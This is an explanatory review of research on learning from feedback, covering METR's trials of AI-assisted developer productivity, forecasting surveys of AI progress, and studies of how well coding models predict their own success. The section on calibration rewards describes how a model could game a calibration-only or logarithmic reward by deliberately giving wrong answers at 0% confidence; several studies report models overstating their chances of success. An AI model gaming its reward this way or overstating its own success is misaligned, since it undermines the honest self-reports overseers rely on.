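The best-known test of whether people can judge an AI system's effect on their own work is a randomised trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the trial. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI tools were allowed. When they were, most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

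Before each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and weeks of using it reduced their error from 43 percentage points to 39.

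Any one developer would have found this very hard to notice. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and programming tasks vary widely in length. If tasks typically take either twice or half the average time, a comparison of eight tasks with seven others will usually be off by around 40% through luck alone. A developer could allow for how hard she expected each task to be, but this would remove only part of the noise. Even the full trial, with 246 tasks, barely ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect.

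A rational developer who began with a forecast of −24% and then got evidence this weak would have ended up close to that forecast, as these developers did. The trial is therefore good evidence that experience can contain too little information to correct a large error. It provides little evidence that people refuse to learn from experience. The 19% figure is based on the developers' own reports of how long each task took, so they had recorded the data that contradicted their impression, but they would have had to compare many tasks and people to see the pattern.

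In a blog post, Willison (2025) doubted that the slowdown was permanent, arguing that AI tools take much longer to master than people expect. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the one with over 50 hours of experience did get faster. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, replied that participants in studies that found gains often had no more experience, and that expert forecasters overestimated the benefit even though they knew how experienced the developers were. He agreed that the trial couldn't show what happens after hundreds of hours of use. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours.

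The dispute is about how useful the tools become with practice. Even if Willison is right that the developers were still learning and would have been faster later, they were wrong to believe they were already faster.

The slowdown is specific to its time and setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and had strict standards, and the models are now old. Becker and colleagues say that the tools might help in less familiar or smaller projects, and that better models might soon help in this setting.

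### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, and new developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals for both figures include zero.

| Change in task time when developers can use AI | Estimate | 95% interval |
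|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In this table, a negative number means that work was faster. METR calls the new result a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The estimate for the original group went from 19% slower to 18% faster in the follow-up, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that it was "essentially unchanged".

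METR doesn't trust the new figures either, because the developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Developers in the trial have to list their tasks before a coin toss decides whether they can use AI. A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without it, and some declined to take part. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists to avoid doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

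Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her 100 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference on six of them and halves the time on the other four, so it cuts her total from 1,000 minutes to 800, or 20%. If she withholds two of those four tasks from the trial, the measured reduction is only 12.5%. If she withholds all four, it is zero. Randomisation can't correct this, because it only applies to tasks that developers submit.

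Other problems probably mattered less. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting for an agent, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline to take part.

METR concludes that the true saving is likely to be larger than the trial measured. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can recognise the tasks on which AI helps most. The first trial showed that they misjudged its average effect. They could still have been right about which tasks it helped more, just as an overconfident forecaster can have good resolution. But their reluctance to work without AI shows only that they believe it saves them time, since they would be reluctant even if that belief were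 wrong.

If the 18% figure is roughly right, a developer who still thinks AI cuts her time by 20% is now close to the truth. She may not have learned this from experience, because the tools may have improved while her estimate stayed the same.

### What METR found next

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Using work logs from January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff did the tasks they gave to an AI agent between 1.5 and 13 times faster than they would have by hand. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the real gain in productivity is much lower, because people don't necessarily produce ten times as much value when a task takes a tenth of the time. They may be doing tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

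Another method is to count code, as Kwa (2026) did using a report by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that AI agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. In the first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task, even though they took longer to finish, which is a reason to doubt that the new code is as concise.

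Neither analysis tests whether people's beliefs have become more accurate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent thought that AI had made them three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. A survey can't show whether they really gained more or whether use strengthened an illusion like the one that Yu and colleagues found.

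METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could find public examples of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also isn't representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they know about its earlier findings and have lowered their estimates towards the truth, much as Friedman's officials became less certain after reading that people like them were overconfident. But the employees may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well, and METR had no measurement of their actual gains to check against.

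## Have forecasts of AI capability improved as results came in?

Forecasts of AI progress should be easier to correct than users' impressions. Someone who predicts next year's best score on a benchmark will know in a year how far off the prediction was, whereas a developer may never find out how much time AI actually saves her. To test whether people do correct their forecasts, researchers have to question the same people again, on similar topics, after the first results are in, but most of the evidence so far compares different people.

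### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held in 2022. In the tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (like those from the Good Judgment Project) made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

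Both groups had underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
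|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The benchmark figures are presumably the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one reached. For an unbiased forecaster, that probability would average 50% over many questions, so the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is hardly an error. The superforecasters' figures are much harder to attribute to bad luck. But their four errors aren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results. Anyone who failed to foresee those advances would have been wrong on every question.

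Participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on both of these climate questions and further off on all four AI questions. This may be because they generally expect less change, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology progresses slowly and less accurate when it progresses quickly. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

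Individual participants in this tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend.

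Participants in the tournament could revise their forecasts over more than one round. In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters were about 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. That same month, Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50%. The superforecasters responded with much higher final forecasts, though some of the increase may be because they had been short of time in the first round.

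### Did machine learning researchers learn?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, claims more directly that forecasts improved. It describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 on forecasts of benchmark scores. In the first year, forecasters badly underestimated progress. They expected a score of about 13% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50%. According to the review, machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

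However, the two years involved different groups of researchers. Steinhardt's first-year impression of what researchers expected came from informal conversations. The second-year forecasts came from experts in the 2022 tournament, who made formal predictions and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. The experts may have done better because they thought harder about the question, or because researchers who volunteer for a tournament know more about AI progress than those Steinhardt talked to.

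Steinhardt is a better example of someone who may have learned. After the first year's failures, he published his own forecasts for June 2023 as probability distributions over possible scores. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were near the middle of his forecasts. He did well, but two results can't establish that he was well calibrated, and he had made no formal forecasts the year before for comparison.

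### Predicting 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of the year. They could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

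| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
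| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration. This is limited evidence that the group was well calibrated, because only about a third of respondents gave a usable range on each question, and all the ranges on a question were checked against the same outcome. The 906 ranges therefore test the group on only seven events.

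The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI's tests, which it used to settle the question, later gave o3 a best score of about 19%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a slight overreaction.

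This shift is good evidence that new results change forecasts within weeks, but not that any individual learned, because different people may have answered before and after the announcement.

Some respondents said that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because such scores would attract scrutiny. A forecaster who judges the technology correctly can therefore still forecast too low by misjudging what companies will disclose.

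The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew to 4.8 times the corrected figure, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the right starting figure.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill.

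### Why the better forecasts don't show learning

The AI Digest respondents were a different group from the 2022 tournament's participants and started with very different beliefs. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People who already expect rapid progress will forecast well in a year of rapid progress, even if they have learned nothing from earlier results.

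The AI Digest respondents also had to look only about one year ahead, while the 2022 participants had to look two to three. The same misjudgement of the pace of progress would therefore produce a much smaller error in the later survey. If a forecaster expects a benchmark score to rise by 10 points a year and it rises by 20, her forecast will be 10 points too low after one year and 30 points too low after three.

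The measures don't match either. The 2022 figures are the probabilities people gave to what actually happened, whereas the AI Digest figures compare a median forecast with an outcome. The median forecast of 62% for Cybench doesn't show whether respondents thought the actual result of 82% was fairly likely or almost impossible.

How forecasters are selected can even change the direction of the error. *2025 in AI predictions* (2025) collects public predictions about 2025 and finds that most of them *overestimated* AI capabilities. Its author notes that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. These people have little in common with the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so comparing the two groups alone would not show that forecasters had overcorrected.

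Short-term accuracy has also been little help so far in judging whose long-term views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

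### Asking the same people again

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can properly test whether their forecasts improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who have answered monthly surveys since June 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer them. On many questions, panellists give a middle estimate and a lower and an upper one, and the outcome should fall between the lower and upper estimates half of the time. Researchers can therefore check panellists' certainty as well as their best guesses.

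Early signs suggest the experts are still underestimating progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already scored 33%.

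A reader's comment on the institute's post makes this apparent leap of five years' expected progress in a few weeks less dramatic. The set had only 15 hard problems, so 14% is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points from chance alone. The question also counts the best score by any model, so one lucky run is enough to raise the answer permanently. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, but it is unclear how far it misjudged the underlying capability.

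The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

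More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year appeared within three weeks. The forecast could still be right, but only if the record rises by no more than about 18 minutes during the rest of the year. This depends partly on which models METR tests. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models long after their release and skip others.

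The experts also seem to have expected a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, but the median expert didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. If both forecasts represent a single view, the horizon would take about two and a half years or more to double after 2026. However, the median answers to two questions can come from different people. Asking each panellist to forecast the whole path of growth would show whether individuals expected this slowdown.

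Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In 2022 they had predicted slower progress than the experts on all four AI questions, and in December 2025 they still tended to predict less progress where the two groups disagreed. This reversal could mean that superforecasters have learned from earlier surprises. It could also be specific to this question, and the superforecasters on the panel may not be the same people who took part in 2022.

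### Did the panellists change their minds?

The spring 2026 survey was the first to repeat a question, asking again how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers only from people who had completed both surveys, so newcomers to the panel couldn't have caused the changes.

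| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Many participants changed their opinions in opposite directions, which these small averages don't show. About 15% raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. We would expect this shift if the superforecasters had underestimated AI and were learning from the results. However, the institute publishes each group's forecasts, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts without taking much account of AI's results. We also can't tell whether either group became more accurate, because the question concerns 2040 and depends on a judgement of historical importance.

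Once enough of its short-term questions have answers, the panel will show whether people who receive results make better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the June and July 2026 survey, reports new predictions but no accuracy scores.

In the meantime, the direction of people's revisions provides some evidence. If a forecaster can predict that she will raise her estimate next month, she should raise it now. So if her revisions keep going in the same direction for long, she is probably reacting too slowly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks how individual forecasters have changed their expected dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Its author treats any hint of how forecasters will soon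 update as a reason to update immediately.

Two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and their capabilities then surge. Both moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. This is more encouraging than a year and a half of revisions in one direction would be. But it is weak evidence of good calibration, because there are only two of them and they work together, so their revisions aren't independent.

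The AI Digest survey partly tests the outlook behind *AI 2027*, because the survey's questions largely follow that scenario's concerns. Progress on the benchmarks related to AI research was about as fast as respondents expected, or faster, except on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't show AI research can be automated, because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real research. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real research could therefore have forecast every score correctly and still reject the scenario.

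### When the answer is a vote

The panel's most disputed question was about three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But respondents had estimated what percentage of panellists *will say* in 2030 that each scenario best matches reality, rather than the chance of each scenario.

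Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 5% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 27.5%, but the share she thinks most likely is 5%. She could reasonably answer with either number, and neither is her probability of rapid progress. The institute accepted the objection and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

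Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, which left no suitable option for people who expected less. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so anyone who expected less could choose the slow scenario. He added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

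That disagreement about what AI can do now is a problem for using the panel as a source of feedback. The panellists may disagree again in 2030, and their vote could then reflect their opinions as much as the facts. A benchmark score measures something narrower, but someone who predicted 14% can't easily dispute a result of 33%.

### Forecasting a risk that may never materialise

For some forecasts, forecasters would learn almost nothing by waiting for the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk at 1% and another at 3%. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 0.99 if the first is right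 and 0.97 if the second is right, so it favours the first only slightly. It would take about 113 such years to shift the odds between them by a factor of ten.

The institute therefore also asked experts how the risk would change if language models reached certain test results, and if companies or governments introduced safeguards. The experts predicted that the risk would rise substantially if models reached those results. People who make such estimates commit in advance to how much a test result should change their minds.

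Imagine an expert who puts the risk at 3% if a model passes a test and 1% if it doesn't, and gives the model a 25% chance of passing. Her overall estimate should be:

0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.5%

If the model passes, she should raise her estimate to 3%, unless she has learned something else relevant, for example that new safeguards are in place. Researchers could ask her again within months to see whether she does. This would test whether she follows her own reasoning, but not whether 3% is correct.

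A forecaster's estimate of the model's chance of passing also matters, and forecasters have a poor record of estimating this. Epoch AI suggests that the AI Digest respondents gave a higher chemical, biological and nuclear risk rating only a 30% chance mainly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts in biology. It cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake. However, a company's risk rating is itself a judgement, and measuring how much a model helps non-experts takes a laboratory trial.

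## Can AI systems learn to predict their own success?

Automated tests can check a coding model's prediction about its own work within minutes, whereas forecasters may wait years to learn whether they were right about AI. Researchers ask the model for the probability that it will complete a task, let it try, and compare its estimates with its results over many tasks. The model can give its estimate before it starts, while it works or after it finishes. An early estimate helps a user decide whether to hand over the task, and a late one helps her decide whether to check the result.

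Barkan and colleagues collected all three kinds of estimate in a December 2025 paper. They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, each model saw 1,140 short Python problems and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that reasoning models could not solve a problem before giving their estimate.

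Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell problems they would solve from ones they wouldn't better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at telling the problems apart, but most Claude models still did worse at the latter than several Llama and GPT models. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at predicting their own success than less capable ones.

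### Contracts with a penalty for failure

The second experiment penalised overconfidence. Each model received nine offers of programming work, one after another. It earned $1 if it accepted a contract and its code passed the tests, and lost $1 if the code failed. The model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would break even, while accepting only those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The model could see all earlier contracts and results in the conversation, and its instructions included a warning that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

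Across 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the right proportion, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even throughout. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make more money, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

The profits rose mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts, since their ability to tell good contracts from bad ones barely improved. But turning down contracts at random would have earned nothing. The average profit per contract is:

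½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

Suppose a model accepts 96% of the tasks it can solve and 90% of those it can't, and earns 3 cents per contract. If it keeps the same estimates but requires a higher probability of success before accepting, it might accept 65% of the tasks it can solve and 35% of those it can't, and earn 15 cents. The stricter threshold lets it profit from its existing ability to tell the two kinds of task apart.

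Barkan and colleagues also found that the models mostly acted on their stated probabilities, accepting a contract when the probability was above some threshold and declining it otherwise. A threshold of 50% would maximise average profit, but the models were risk-averse and required a higher probability, so a small fall in confidence could lead to many more refusals. Their decisions made sense given their estimates, although those estimates were too high.

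At the ninth contract, every model still predicted success on more than half of the tasks. This can be reasonable for a model that started out confident. Under the updating formula for users of AI systems, someone whose initial estimate is 90%, weighted as ten imaginary trials, should still estimate 72% after four successes in eight attempts. GPT-4.1's predictions are harder to justify because they hardly changed.

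The contracts also included only tasks that either all or none of the original models had solved. This left out tasks of middling difficulty, which probably made it easier to judge which contracts to accept.

### Does working on the task help?

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They could use up to 70 commands per task and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task.

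The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, so their estimates at first became more informative. Their confidence then rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and by the late steps their estimates separated successes from failures less well than at the start.

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence instead fell as a repair progressed. At three points during each repair, they asked a second agent, built on the same model, to estimate the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters, while the actual success rate was 27%. The estimate fell more on successful repairs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), so a falling estimate did not indicate that a repair would fail.

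The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues had each model judge its own progress. The models and tasks also differed.

Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro gave its repairs an average 99% chance of success. Once they were finished, its average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of them worked. Yet for all three models in the study, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences could be due to chance. One possible reason is that seeing plausible code makes an agent too confident in a repair that doesn't work. On one task, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting. An agent that saw the finished code thought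 the logic was sound and gave 82%, but the repair failed.

### Looking for bugs instead of checking

An agent that has to find bugs can't rely on the code looking reasonable. One repair to a library catalogue added a missing field to the list of data that the program fetched. The ordinary reviewer thought this sensible and gave the repair an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that a later step would drop the new field, so it gave the repair a 25% chance, and the repair did fail.

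| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, bug hunt | AUC, ordinary review | AUC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Bug-hunting lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and cost a little over twice as much. Measured by AUC, only Gemini's and Claude's estimates became more informative, and that could be due to chance. All three models would still have earned a better Brier score by answering 50% every time.

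### Results from newer models

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder test. In August 2026 they asked it to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions. They later removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, in about three weeks.

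But its estimates helped predict which problems it would solve. It solved four of the 17 problems for which its estimate was at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. The AUC was 0.714, well above what Kaddour and colleagues found for code reviews. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to choose which problems to start with, and divide each estimate by six to get a realistic chance of success.

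With only nine successes, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.10, and even that is too low because some of the problems were linked, with one argument solving two of them and another solving three. The study also covers only problems that the model had rated at 50% or more, so the model may have underestimated its chances on some of the problems the study left out.

*Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and larger models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B by 22 and 38. On the harder benchmark, the three models were overconfident by 15, 24 and 41 points. They lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. Moore and Healy would expect this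 pattern even from an unbiased judge who is unsure how hard a task is.

### Changing the model itself

In the contract experiment, the feedback was only text in the conversation. A model can use such text while it is available, but the text doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The model therefore starts a new conversation as overconfident as before unless someone supplies the record again. The effects of training persist because training changes the weights.

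Developers commonly train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a probability p that it was right, and changed the reward to:

reward = y − (p − y)²

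Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer really has a probability q of being right, the first term averages q and the penalty averages q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Subtracting one from the other gives:

average reward = q² − (p − q)²

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, p, equals q, the probability that its answer is right. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40 and stating 50% earns 0.45. The q² term also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right. When the stated confidence is accurate, an answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 on average, while one that is 40% likely earns only 0.16.

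Rewarding calibration alone would be dangerous because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An honest attempt with 70% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.21. Under the full reward, the honest attempt scores 0.49 on average and the deliberately wrong answer scores zero.

Some proper scoring rules are not safe in this way. The logarithmic rule penalises confident errors without limit, and its penalty for an honest 50% confidence is about 0.69, which exceeds the average reward of 0.5 for correctness. A model would therefore score better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it.

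### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model couldn't always know the answer. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The calibration gap in the table is the difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, averaged across bands of confidence.

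| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration gap, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration gap, unfamiliar | AUC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with calibration penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model got 37% of the familiar questions wrong and had a calibration gap of 0.37, as it would if it assigned near certainty to every answer. The new reward almost eliminated this gap with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the new reward halved the gap, but the typical error was still large, at 21 points. For a version trained on mathematics problems, the gap on unfamiliar questions similarly fell from 0.49 to 0.25.

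The model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which performance feedback didn't achieve for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees. It had far more practice than their 2,200 questions, and it already had some of the information before the new training. Damani and colleagues calculated the average probability that the ordinarily trained model assigned to the words of its answers. On familiar questions, this average had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the model's stated confidence. The new reward raised the AUC of stated confidence to 0.69, so on these questions it may mostly have taught the model to report information already in its internal probabilities. On unfamiliar questions, the newly trained model's stated confidence had a higher AUC than the average probability (0.68 against 0.60).

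Asking a model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the gap much less than changing the reward did. When the ordinarily trained model had to do this analysis before stating its confidence, its gap on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Knowing which tasks, but not which attempts

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and a sensible step doesn't guarantee success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore scored the confidence an agent stated at each step against the final result of the attempt. The agent used a version of the same small 2024 model tuned to follow instructions, and it did household tasks in a text-based game.

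The calibration gap fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the details of the reward. But much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rare success was. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration gap, even though its confidence would not have distinguished successful attempts from failed ones.

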